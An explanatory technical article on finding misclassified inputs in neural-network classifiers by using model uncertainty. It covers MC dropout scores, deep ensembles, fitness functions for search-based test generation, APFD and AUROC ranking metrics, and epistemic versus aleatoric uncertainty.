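# Model uncertainty as a fitness signal for finding misclassified inputs

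## Searching for inputs where a classifier and its label disagree

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from examples. Even accurate networks make mistakes, and nobody can find those mistakes by reading the code, so testers look for inputs that the network gets wrong. One way is to favor inputs the model is uncertain about, meaning that the network spreads its output over several classes or that repeated runs give different results. Testers hope that these inputs show what the network has not learned. To make the runs differ, they often use test-time dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network on each run. Testers can use uncertainty to rank existing inputs or to guide a search that generates new ones, but evidence that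 it works for ranking is not enough to show that it works for search.

### Outputs, labels and the oracle problem

For a task with $C$ classes, the network returns $C$ probabilities that add up to one, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities come from a function called softmax at the end of the network. The layers before it produce a raw score $z_j$ for each class, and softmax turns the scores into shares:

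$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax confidence is the score a classifier gives its predicted class in one ordinary run. A digit classifier that returns 0.90 for "4", 0.08 for "9" and 0.02 for all other digits combined predicts "4" with a softmax confidence of 0.90. Softmax produces scores that add up to 1 for any input, so a confidence of 0.90 doesn't mean the prediction has a 90% chance of being right. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a slightly altered picture that people see as an ostrich but a network classifies as a panda with 99% confidence.

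A label is the class that an input is supposed to have, usually assigned by a person who looked at the input. A classifier and a label disagree when the predicted class differs from the label. The disagreement is a misclassification only if the label is right. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), defines an error as a deviation between the model's output and the expected outcome. This definition does not specify where the expected outcome comes from.

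Software engineers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and the lack of a practical one is the oracle problem. For some ordinary programs, a short script can serve as the oracle, for example by checking that a sorting function returned its numbers in ascending order. No such script exists for checking whether a picture shows a truck. Byun and colleagues point out that an automated oracle would make the network unnecessary. So although test inputs are often abundant and nearly free, people have to label them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that several annotators typically cross-check each label, and that fields such as medical diagnosis need specialists.

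### Ranking a pool and generating new inputs

Suppose a tester has a large pool of unlabelled images and enough money to label only a small part of it. Prioritisation means ordering the pool so that the likely errors come first. Without labels to show which images are misclassified, the tester ranks them by the model's uncertainty, then labels from the top until the money runs out.

A simple version is the method that Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, introduced. They run the network once on every input and compute

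$$\xi = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j^2$$

which is the chance that two classes drawn at random from the output distribution differ. An output of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.64 and an output of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) scores 0.34, so the tester labels the near-tie before the clear case. The score is highest when all classes have the same probability. Computing it takes seconds for thousands of images, so practically all of the cost lies in the labelling.

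Generating inputs is different because each new input comes with a label. The tester may change a labelled image slightly and assume that the label still holds, or ask a generator for an image of a 7 and record "7" as the label. In either case, a computer can immediately check whether the classifier disagrees with the label, with no person involved.

When an input is generated or altered, its label is an assumption. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, give examples of generated images on which digit classifiers disagreed with the intended label. One was intended as a 9 and people also read it as a 9, so the classifier was wrong. Another was a clear digit but not the intended one, so the label was wrong. A third was not a digit at all. Only the 9 is valid, meaning that a person recognises the image as belonging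 to the task and accepts its label. Some studies use no label. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, count a case when the prediction on an altered image differs from the prediction on the original, or when two classifiers give different answers. They note that a changed prediction is not a definitive error.

The search needs a generator because nearly all of the $256^{784}$ possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades are noise. A generative model learns from real images how to turn a short list of numbers into a plausible picture. These lists are points in the latent space, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of pixels (32 is enough for handwritten digits in some studies). A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses images into codes and a decoder that rebuilds the images from them. In a generative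 adversarial network, a generator is trained to produce images that a second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, will classify as real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps. A model that is also given the class of each image during training can generate images of a requested class.

A latent space is useful for testing because neighbouring codes usually give similar images. A small step changes the slant or thickness of a digit, whereas a small random change of pixels would only add specks. Duan and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of such a space for the digits 8 and 9. Each digit forms a cluster, and inside the clusters the classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class. In the band between them, it gives about half to each class. A search for uncertain inputs will tend to end up in that band. Many of the images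 there still look like plausible digits, but a person might also hesitate between an 8 and a 9, and in those cases the generator's label is in doubt.

### Search with a fitness signal

One way to find disagreements is to try generated inputs at random. Search-based testing instead treats the task as an optimisation problem. It gives each candidate input a score, called its fitness, then keeps and varies the candidates with better scores. Maryam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm for this search.

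1. Start from the latent code of an image that the classifier gets right.
2. Make a population of variants by adding a little random noise to the code.
3. Turn each code into an image, run the classifier on it and compute the fitness.
4. If some image produces a disagreement, return it and stop. Otherwise keep the codes with the best fitness and drop the rest.
5. Refill the population. Cut the codes of two survivors at a random point, join the front of one to the back of the other, add noise, and go back to step 3.

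When the best fitness has not changed since the last round, the algorithm doubles the amount of noise.

The selection in step 4 is only as good as the fitness. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) explains this with a function that does something special only when its input `x` equals 42. If the fitness is the distance |x − 42|, to be minimised, 59 scores better than 61, so a search at 60 can move step by step to 42. If the fitness is "yes" at 42 and "no" everywhere else, 59, 60 and 61 all score the same. A region of equal values is called a plateau, and simple searches get stuck on it. For example, the basic hill climber that *SHIFT* (Han, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline checks the neighbours one step away and stops if none is better.

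Counting disagreements has the same defect as the yes-or-no test for 42. For an accurate classifier, the count is zero for almost every input, so until the search finds a misclassified input, all members of the population score the same and step 4 has no basis for selecting among them.

Guiding the search matters more when disagreements are rare. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) mainly studies a search for high dropout uncertainty in a latent space, but it also samples codes at random for comparison. Random sampling took 300,256 generated digit images to find 1,000 disagreements, or about one in 300. For images of clothing, where the classifier was less accurate, it took 12,128, or about one in 12. A tester hardly needs guidance when one image in 12 is a disagreement, but guidance could help at one in 300, provided that computing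 the fitness takes no more effort than the wasted samples.

A better fitness is graded, so that it shows progress before the first disagreement. *DeepHyperion*, a test generator for digit classifiers and driving systems, follows the general rule that fitness should measure how close the system is to misbehaving. For a self-driving car, *DeepHyperion* (2021) takes half the width of the lane minus the car's distance from the lane's centre, a number that falls as the car drifts and turns negative when it leaves the lane. The equivalent for a classifier, which Maryam and colleagues also use, is a margin:

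$$\text{fitness}(x) = p_{\text{label}}(x) - \max_{j \neq \text{label}} p_j(x)$$

The search tries to lower the margin. An image with the label "4" and the output from the earlier example (0.90 for "4", 0.08 for "9") has a margin of 0.82. A variant with 0.55 for "4" and 0.43 for "9" has a margin of 0.12, so it is a better parent for the next round, although the classifier still gets both images right. When the margin is below zero, the prediction and the label disagree.

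Unlike uncertainty, the margin depends on the label. With two classes, both measures favour the same candidates as long as the correct class has the higher probability. Once the wrong class leads, the margin keeps improving but uncertainty falls. For example, if the output is (0.02, 0.98) and the label is the first class, the margin is −0.96, close to the best possible value. The *DeepGini* score is 0.04, down from 0.50 when the classes tie, so a search for high uncertainty computed from a single ordinary run would discard this input even though it is a confident mistake. A negative margin implies disagreement with the label by definition, whereas the link between high uncertainty and disagreement is an empirical claim that may not hold for every classifier.

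Choosing tests by uncertainty is older than its use on neural networks. Walkinshaw and Fraser applied it to ordinary software in *Uncertainty-Driven Black-Box Test Data Generation* (2016). They fitted a committee of rough models to a program's known inputs and outputs. In each round, they drew 1,000 random inputs and ran the program on the five for which the models' predictions were most spread out. After 60 rounds, the method had on average exposed more planted faults than both random testing and a variant that spreads its inputs out, in all eight pieces of Java code. The difference was statistically significant in four of the eight. They took the technique from active learning, a branch of machine learning that uses a model's uncertainty to choose which examples people should label next for training.

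Neither precedent establishes whether a classifier's uncertainty helps find inputs it misclassifies. Active learning selects examples to improve the model, and these may not be examples it gets wrong. Walkinshaw and Fraser measured the uncertainty of models that approximated the program, then ran the program itself to get its actual output. A tester who uses a classifier's uncertainty to find its mistakes relies on a signal from the same model that makes them.

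### Scoring an ordering with APFD and AUROC

Studies of prioritisation need a number for how early an ordering places the errors. The usual one is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. For $N$ inputs of which $M$ are errors, at positions $r_1, \dots, r_M$ in the ordering,

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

If two of ten inputs are errors and they are ranked first and fourth, their positions add up to 5, so APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. A perfect ordering, with the errors first and second, would get 0.90, and the worst ordering would get 0.10. Random ordering gets 0.5 on average, and *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) uses that baseline to judge whether a method works at all.

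AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of an error and a correct prediction. The error ranked first scores higher than all eight correct predictions, and the error ranked fourth scores higher than six, since two correct predictions rank above it. The error therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

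The two scores carry the same information once the share of errors, $f = M/N$, is known. The best possible APFD is $1 - f/2$ and the worst is $f/2$, so the range between them is $1 - f$. Each correct prediction that stands ahead of an error pushes that error back by one place and lowers both scores by a fixed amount. AUROC is therefore one minus the shortfall from the best APFD, taken as a share of the range:

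$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1 - f/2 - \text{APFD}}{1 - f}$$

With $f = 0.2$ and an APFD of 0.80, this gives 1 − 0.10/0.80 = 0.875, as before.

Raw APFD values from pools with different error rates are not comparable, because the ceiling of APFD depends on $f$. For example, Li and colleagues ranked inputs by softmax confidence, lowest first. APFD was 0.887 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with an error rate of 4.63%, and 0.869 on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes with an error rate of 11.22%. The ceilings are 0.977 for SVHN and 0.944 for ImageNet-100. Converting APFD to AUROC gives 0.906 for SVHN and 0.915 for ImageNet-100, so the method does better on ImageNet-100 by AUROC, although its raw APFD is lower there.

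Studies also define APFD differently, so readers have to check which version each one uses. Feng and colleagues and *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) both rescale it so that the worst ordering gets 0 and the best gets 1. The rescaled number is AUROC, but both works still call it APFD. Byun and colleagues (2019) plot errors found against inputs labelled and divide the area under that curve by the area under the ideal curve. Their APFD is about 0.89 for the ten-input example, compared with 0.80 under the standard formula. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) also reports a ratio of areas, under a different name, and adds a version restricted to the top of the list, which makes sense for a tester who can label only a few inputs.

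## How test-time dropout and Monte Carlo sampling produce an uncertainty score

A trained network normally returns the same output each time it runs on the same input, so repeated runs add no information unless dropout is on. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed measuring the model's uncertainty by the spread of its outputs across repeated dropout runs, a method they derived from Bayesian statistics.

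### The procedure

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, and passes on a single result. Dropout began as a training technique to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a network fits its training examples so closely that it does poorly on new ones. During training, dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero. The dropout rate is the chance of dropping any given unit, and a mask is one random pattern of kept and dropped units. Each training example gets a new mask every time it passes through the network.

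Suppose a layer outputs (2, 1, 3, 0.5) and the dropout rate is 0.5. A mask that keeps only the first and third units turns this into (2, 0, 3, 0). Many programs then divide by the chance of keeping a unit, here 0.5, which gives (4, 0, 6, 0) and keeps the average output over many masks the same as the original. Another mask might keep the last three units and give (0, 2, 6, 1) after the same division.

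After training, users normally switch dropout off. All units then take part, and the result is the ordinary run that gives softmax confidence. To get a dropout score, the tester leaves dropout on instead:

1. Train the network with dropout.
2. Keep dropout on when the network makes predictions.
3. Run the same input $T$ times with a new mask each time, and record the probability $p_{tc}$ that run $t$ gives to class $c$.
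4. Average the probabilities of each class over the runs:

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{tc}$$

5. Summarise the spread of the probabilities as one number.

Steps 3 and 4 use Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a quantity from repeated random draws. A layer of 128 units has $2^{128}$ possible masks, too many to run, but the average over a random sample of them approximates the average over all of them. This method is usually called MC dropout.

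The averaged probabilities also give a prediction, which can differ from the one the model makes with dropout off. The tester has to choose which prediction to compare with the label. If the finished product runs with dropout off, the errors that matter are those in the second prediction.

Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the procedure on a small digit classifier with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer. They rotated an image of a 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran the network 100 times on each. It predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. On the first image, the raw score for class 1 was far above the others in every run. On the images it classified as a 5, the ranges of the raw scores for different classes overlapped, and the softmax output could take almost any value between 0 and 1 depending on the dropout mask. A single run on such an image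 could have returned a 5 with high confidence.

### Dropout as approximate inference over weights

Training normally produces one setting of the weights, although other settings might fit the training examples about as well. The choice between them matters for a new input only if they give different predictions, in which case the training data don't determine the answer.

Bayesian statistics turns this idea into a calculation. It starts from a prior $p(\omega)$, a probability distribution over all the weights $\omega$ before training. The training data $D$ turn the prior into a posterior $p(\omega \mid D)$, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for an input $x$ is then an average over all settings of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

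$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

For a neural network, nobody can compute this integral exactly. Variational inference is a standard way around the problem. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising it amounts to minimising

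$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(D \mid \omega)\, d\omega + \text{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The first term is large when $q$ puts much of its probability on weights that fit the data badly, and the second is large when $q$ is far from the prior.

For $q$, Gal and Ghahramani chose a distribution that already has the form of dropout. Each layer $i$ has a matrix $M_i$ of learned weights and a vector $z_i$ of random zeros and ones, and its actual weights are

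$$W_i = M_i \cdot \text{diag}(z_i)$$

The multiplication sets a column of $M_i$ to zero wherever $z_i$ contains a zero. That has the same effect as dropping the unit whose output the column multiplies, so drawing weights from $q$ is the same as applying a dropout mask.

They then showed that ordinary dropout training minimises an estimate of the expression above. Estimating the first term with one random mask per training example gives the usual training loss. The second term becomes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, known as weight decay. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore fits $q$. Each mask at test time is a draw from $q$, so averaging $T$ runs gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the Bayesian prediction with $q$ in place of the posterior.

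The result depends on several assumptions, which Gal and Ghahramani set out in a separate appendix:

- Dropout comes before every layer of weights.
- The prior over the weights is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero.
- The strength of the weight decay matches the other settings. For the first layer it is $\lambda = k\,l^2 / (2N\tau)$, where $k$ is the chance of keeping a unit and $N$ the number of training examples. The length-scale $l$ expresses how smooth the modeller expects the function to be, and $\tau$ is the precision of the outputs, which is high when they contain little noise. For classification, $\tau$ is 1.
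- The layers have many units. The KL term has no exact formula for this $q$, so the derivation replaces each zero-or-weight choice with two very narrow Gaussians and uses an approximation that needs a large number of hidden units.

Even if all of these hold, the derivation shows only that training looks for the best $q$ of this particular form, not that the best one is close to the true posterior. Smith and Gal (2018) call the approximation fairly crude in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*.

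Gal and Ghahramani also tested the resulting uncertainty on ten regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, such as a house price. They measured the log-likelihood of held-out data, which is high when a model gives high probability to the true values and low when it is confidently wrong. Dropout scored better than two other approximate Bayesian methods on all ten datasets. The networks were very small, with 50 hidden units in the standard set-up, and log-likelihood depends on the whole predicted distribution. The comparison supports dropout as an approximation that takes little compute, but it doesn't measure how well an image classifier's uncertainty can be used to find its errors.

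### Formulas for the score

Softmax confidence, $\max_c p_c$, and the top-two margin need only one ordinary run, so studies often use them as a baseline for dropout. The top-two margin, which Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, call the prediction confidence score, is the gap between the largest and the second-largest probability:

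$$\text{margin}(x) = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

This score involves no label and can't be negative, unlike the margin that search-based testing uses as a fitness. Both one-run scores are low when the model is uncertain, so a tester ranks inputs from lowest to highest score.

Among the dropout scores, predictive entropy measures the spread of the averaged probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

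Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten.

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs:

$$I = H - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_{tc} \log p_{tc}$$

If every run returns the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and mutual information is zero, no matter how spread out those probabilities are. Mutual information is high when individual runs are confident but favour different classes. In the Bayesian reading, it is how much we would expect to learn about the weights from the input's true label. Smith and Gal point out that it can never exceed predictive entropy, so an input with low entropy always has low mutual information.

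The variation ratio only counts votes. Each run votes for its most probable class, and $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$. Zhang and colleagues define two forms:

$$\text{VR} = 1 - \frac{\max_c n_c}{T}, \qquad \text{VRO} = 1 - \frac{n_{\hat y}}{T}$$

VR uses the most common vote as its reference class, while VRO uses the ordinary prediction $\hat y$, which the network makes with dropout off. The two scores are equal when the ordinary prediction also wins the vote. If all 100 runs vote for 9 but the ordinary prediction is 4, VR is 0, meaning completely certain, and VRO is 1, meaning as uncertain as possible.

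Other works use the name "variation ratio" for different calculations. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) defines it as $1 - \max_c \bar p_c$, using averaged probabilities instead of votes. If every run returns (0.6, 0.4), this version gives 0.4, whereas counting votes gives 0.

Some studies use the variance of the softmax probabilities across runs, averaged over the classes, as the uncertainty score. Smith and Gal showed that this score is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. They suggest this is why such an improvised score works fairly well in practice.

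A network that predicts a number has no class probabilities, and one ordinary run gives no measure of spread. If run $t$ predicts $\hat y_t$, the dropout estimate of the variance is

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t^2 - \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t \right)^2$$

Byun and colleagues studied a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line of a runway. Suppose four runs on one image give 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, and four runs on another give 0.5, 1.0, 3.0 and 3.5. Both average 2 metres, but the variance is 0.005 for the first and 1.625 for the second. Byun and colleagues leave out the term $1/\tau$, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every input.

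### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs, and every dropout run on a picture returns (0.5, 0.5). The average is also (0.5, 0.5), so predictive entropy is $-2 \times 0.5 \times \ln 0.5 = 0.693$. Each run also has an entropy of 0.693, so mutual information is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0.

On another picture, half the runs return (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). The average is again (0.5, 0.5), so predictive entropy is again 0.693. But each run gives one class all the probability and therefore has zero entropy, so mutual information is 0.693 − 0 = 0.693. Predictive entropy is the same for both pictures, even though every run returns a tie on the first and the runs split between opposite classes on the second. A score from a single ordinary run can't distinguish the pictures either if that run returns (0.5, 0.5) for both.

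| Output of the runs | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variation ratio (VR) | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) every time | 0.693 | 0 | depends on how ties break | 0 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half (0.51, 0.49), half (0.49, 0.51) | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4), (0.3, 0.7) | 0.647 | 0.120 | 0.25 | 0.053 |

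The row with 0.51 and 0.49 shows a weakness of counting votes. The runs hardly differ, and mutual information is close to zero, but the tiny differences change which class gets the vote. The variation ratio is as high as when the runs strongly disagree. A high variation ratio can therefore mean that the input lies close to the boundary between two classes, even if dropping units barely changes the output.

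The last row is closer to what a tester would see. The average is (0.65, 0.35), and three of the four runs predict cat. Only 0.120 of the 0.647 predictive entropy comes from differences between the runs, and the rest comes from uncertainty within individual runs.

### Sampling error

Every dropout score is an estimate from $T$ random masks, so scoring the same input again gives a different number. For VRO the error is easy to calculate. If a share $v$ of all possible masks would vote against the ordinary prediction, the standard error of the estimate is

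$$\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{T}}$$

For $v = 0.5$ this is about 0.16 with 10 runs, 0.05 with 100 and 0.016 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

An error of 0.16 is large enough to rank two inputs in the wrong order. If one input has a true ratio of 0.5 and another has 0.4, then with 10 runs each, the less uncertain input gets the higher score about 25% of the time. The two tie another 16% of the time, because 10 runs allow only 11 possible scores. With 100 runs each, the order is wrong about 7% of the time.

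Other scores are also too low on average when $T$ is small. VR is the share of votes outside the most common class, and that class is chosen from the same votes, so chance majorities lower the score. For an input with a true even split between two classes, VR should be 0.5, but it averages about 0.38 with 10 runs and 0.46 with 100. Predictive entropy and mutual information have a similar bias. In the example where half the masks give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), two random runs agree half the time, and mutual information is then zero. Its average is 0.35 with two runs and 0.64 with ten, compared with a true value of 0.693.

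Noise affects a search more than a single ranking. Some of the candidates that survive each round are ordinary inputs that scored high only because of the masks they happened to get. Scoring the survivors again with new masks would identify them. A tester could also use the same $T$ masks for all candidates, which makes every score repeatable and usually makes comparisons between similar inputs more precise, but the search may then find inputs that score high only under those masks.

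The number of runs, $T$, varies widely across papers. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots of a regression model and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Smith and Gal used 20 on photographs of cats and dogs. Byun and colleagues compared 10 with 100, because the number needed for a ranking has to be measured.

### What the extra runs cost

Dropout scoring runs the classifier $T$ times per candidate, instead of once. A search that scores 100 candidates in each of 100 rounds needs 10,000 runs with softmax confidence and a million with dropout at $T = 100$. Random sampling of generated digits found a disagreement about once in 300 images, while 300 classifier runs would score only three candidates with dropout at $T = 100$. Generating each image also takes compute, so the comparison depends on how much the generator needs relative to the classifier.

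The runs don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can do many of them at once. Gal and Ghahramani note that this can take the same time as one run, although the total computation still grows with $T$. If only the last layers have dropout, the program can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest, so the extra runs need much less computation.

### Dropout rate and placement

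The dropout rate affects how much the runs differ. For a unit that adds up inputs $x_j$ with weights $w_j$, and a dropout rate $d$, the variance of the sum across masks is

$$\frac{d}{1-d} \sum_j (w_j x_j)^2$$

if the program rescales the kept inputs in the usual way. With the same weights, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine. At a rate of zero, all runs are identical and mutual information is always zero.

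Retraining complicates this, because a network trained with a different dropout rate learns different weights. When Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the one with a rate of 0.1 at first showed less uncertainty than the one with 0.2, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end of training. *Deep Insights*, a chapter on the behaviour of dropout networks, reports that lower rates still give lower uncertainty after training if network size is fixed, and that larger networks need higher rates. The carbon dioxide result comes from one type of network on one small dataset, so training may not cancel out the effect of the dropout rate in the network a tester is using.

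Gal, Hron and Kendall, in *Concrete Dropout*, argue that well-calibrated uncertainty, meaning scores that match how often the model is wrong, requires a search over dropout rates. The search retrains the network for each rate, which is prohibitive for large models. They propose a dropout variant with a continuous mask, which avoids the search. Calibration matters less for ranking, which uses only the order of the scores. It matters a great deal if the tester sets a fixed threshold or compares scores from two networks.

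The theory requires dropout before every layer of weights, but image classifiers often have it only near the end. The digit network in the rotation experiment had dropout only before its last layer. Gal and colleagues used two dropout layers in their digit classifier, with rates of 0.25 and 0.5, both after the convolutional layers that extract visual features. In such networks, the early layers don't change between runs. If they turn two different images into the same features, the images get the same distribution of scores, even if one of them looks nothing like the training data. The uncertainty score then reflects uncertainty about how to classify the features, but not about the features themselves.

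The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, also affects the uncertainty estimate. In the carbon dioxide experiment, uncertainty kept growing with distance from the training data in networks with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, but levelled off in networks with tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1.

### Networks trained without dropout

Some networks already contain dropout layers that are off at prediction time, so the tester only has to switch them back on. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *UNCERTAINTY-WIZARD*, built a tool that does this for models in Keras, a widely used neural network library. They found that switching dropout on after training takes major code changes without the tool.

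A tester could insert a dropout layer into a network trained without dropout, and its outputs would vary between runs. But the weights weren't trained with units missing, and the Bayesian derivation doesn't apply because training never fitted $q$. A high score might then mean only that the network performs poorly when units are dropped.

Retraining only the end of a network takes less computation than retraining all of it. Smith and Gal took a ResNet, a standard image classifier, already trained on a large set of photographs, and replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. They trained only the new part on cats and dogs. The averaged dropout prediction was less accurate than the ordinary one. They suspect that the dropout rate was too high, since only some of the features from the late layers help to tell cats from dogs.

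Any retraining also produces a new network, which may fail on different inputs than the network users will get. A tester can compute the uncertainty with the retrained copy and check for disagreements with the original, but then the uncertainty and the errors come from different models. When retraining isn't possible, the tester can still use the one-run scores.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks instead of random dropout masks. The networks usually have the same structure but start from different random weights, so they end training with different weights. The tester runs the input through each network once and applies the formulas above, using each network's output in place of the output of a dropout run.

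Smith and Gal explain why an ensemble of dropout networks may capture more of the uncertainty than a single one. The posterior can have many separate peaks, each a group of weight settings that fit the data well. The masks of one dropout network stay close to one peak, whereas networks with different starting points may reach several. Smith and Gal trained a small ensemble of dropout networks on handwritten digits and pooled all the runs. The ensemble was confident about fewer meaningless generated images than a single dropout network was. They compared maps of a latent space by eye, and they caution that an ensemble is not guaranteed to match the true posterior.

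As of early 2021, Weiss and Tonella described deep ensembles as the most effective of the common methods on average, though in some cases scores from a single run detected wrong predictions better than both ensembles and dropout. An ensemble of $n$ networks takes $n$ times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Dropout needs no extra training if the network already uses it, but it usually needs more runs for each input. Running five networks takes less computation than 100 dropout passes through a network of the same size, so an ensemble could take less computation overall in a long search that scores many candidates. However, the tester needs the training data to build an ensemble, and four of the five networks would not be the one under test.

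## Why uncertainty might indicate unfamiliar or misclassified inputs

Training determines how a network behaves on inputs like the training examples, but leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely open. Networks that fit the training examples equally well can therefore give different predictions on an unfamiliar input. When they do, the prediction is more likely to be wrong, which is the case for using dropout scores to find errors.

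Fitting a curve to points illustrates the first two steps. If all the points lie between x = 0 and x = 1, the many curves that pass close to them nearly coincide at x = 0.5 but can be far apart at x = 5, where no points constrain them. Dropout should produce these different curves, one for each mask.

Testers have mostly assumed that this reasoning carries over to neural networks and then looked at the results. Byun and colleagues argued only that no practical model is always right, so uncertain inputs may be more likely to expose errors. In *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019) used dropout classifiers to detect faults, including kinds missing from the training data. They tried to show with information theory that such faults would produce high uncertainty. The analysis was inconclusive, so they stated the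 claim as a conjecture and tested it.

### Lack of data and noise

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as having seen too few examples of a handwriting style. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 stays ambiguous no matter how many other digits the network learns from. The most cited definition of epistemic uncertainty is that enough data can explain it away. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) traces this definition to Kendall and Gal (2017).

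The dropout formulas seem to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because predictive entropy is the sum of the runs' average entropy and mutual information. Researchers commonly treat the average entropy as aleatoric and mutual information as epistemic. On this reading, a picture is noisy if every run returns (0.5, 0.5), and the network hasn't learned to classify it if half the runs return (1, 0) and half return (0, 1). *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which applies dropout to networks that label every pixel of an image, describes mutual information as isolating epistemic uncertainty. Byun and colleagues did not try to separate the two, arguing that a network can do so only if its designers build it to predict both.

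The distinction matters to a tester because both kinds of uncertainty can accompany errors. A classifier's prediction will often differ from the label of a smudged digit, but people may disagree with that label too. An error caused by missing training data is more useful because it shows something the network could have learned.

### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Ambiguous inputs also differ from unfamiliar ones. An input is ambiguous if it lies between classes, so that two or more labels are plausible. It is unfamiliar if it lies far from the training data, whether or not more than one label is plausible.

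Li and colleagues illustrated the difference between ambiguity and unfamiliarity with two moons, a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A score based on ambiguity was high along the boundary between the crescents, where it caught many errors, but low far from the boundary, even where there was no training data. A score based on unfamiliarity was high for misclassified points far from both crescents but too low for errors near the boundary.

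Both scores start from an estimate of how densely the training examples of each class surround an input. Ambiguity compares the densities of the predicted class and the next most likely class, while unfamiliarity uses only the density of the predicted class. If the two classes are equally common and their densities at some input are 0.0001 and 0.000001, the first class has a probability of 0.0001/0.000101, or 99%. The input is barely ambiguous, but it is unfamiliar because there is almost no training data near it. At another input where both densities are 0.5, the input is familiar but ambiguous, because each class has a probability of 50%.

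Li and colleagues group softmax confidence with the measures of unfamiliarity and the top-two margin with the measures of ambiguity. With two classes, however, both scores rank all inputs in the same order, so softmax confidence misses the same inputs as the margin. Softmax confidence can even rise with distance from the training data. If the first class's raw score exceeds the second's by x, the first class has probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is 0.88 at x = 2 and 0.99995 at x = 10, even if all the training data lie below x = 3.

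Dropout corrects this only if different masks favour different classes. If three runs have slopes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, their score differences at x = 10 are 5, 10 and 15. Despite this spread, all three runs give the first class a probability above 0.99, so mutual information is close to zero. If one of the slopes were −0.5, that run would give the other class a probability above 0.99, and mutual information would be high. An unfamiliar input therefore raises a classifier's dropout score only if it makes some runs favour a different class or come close to a tie.

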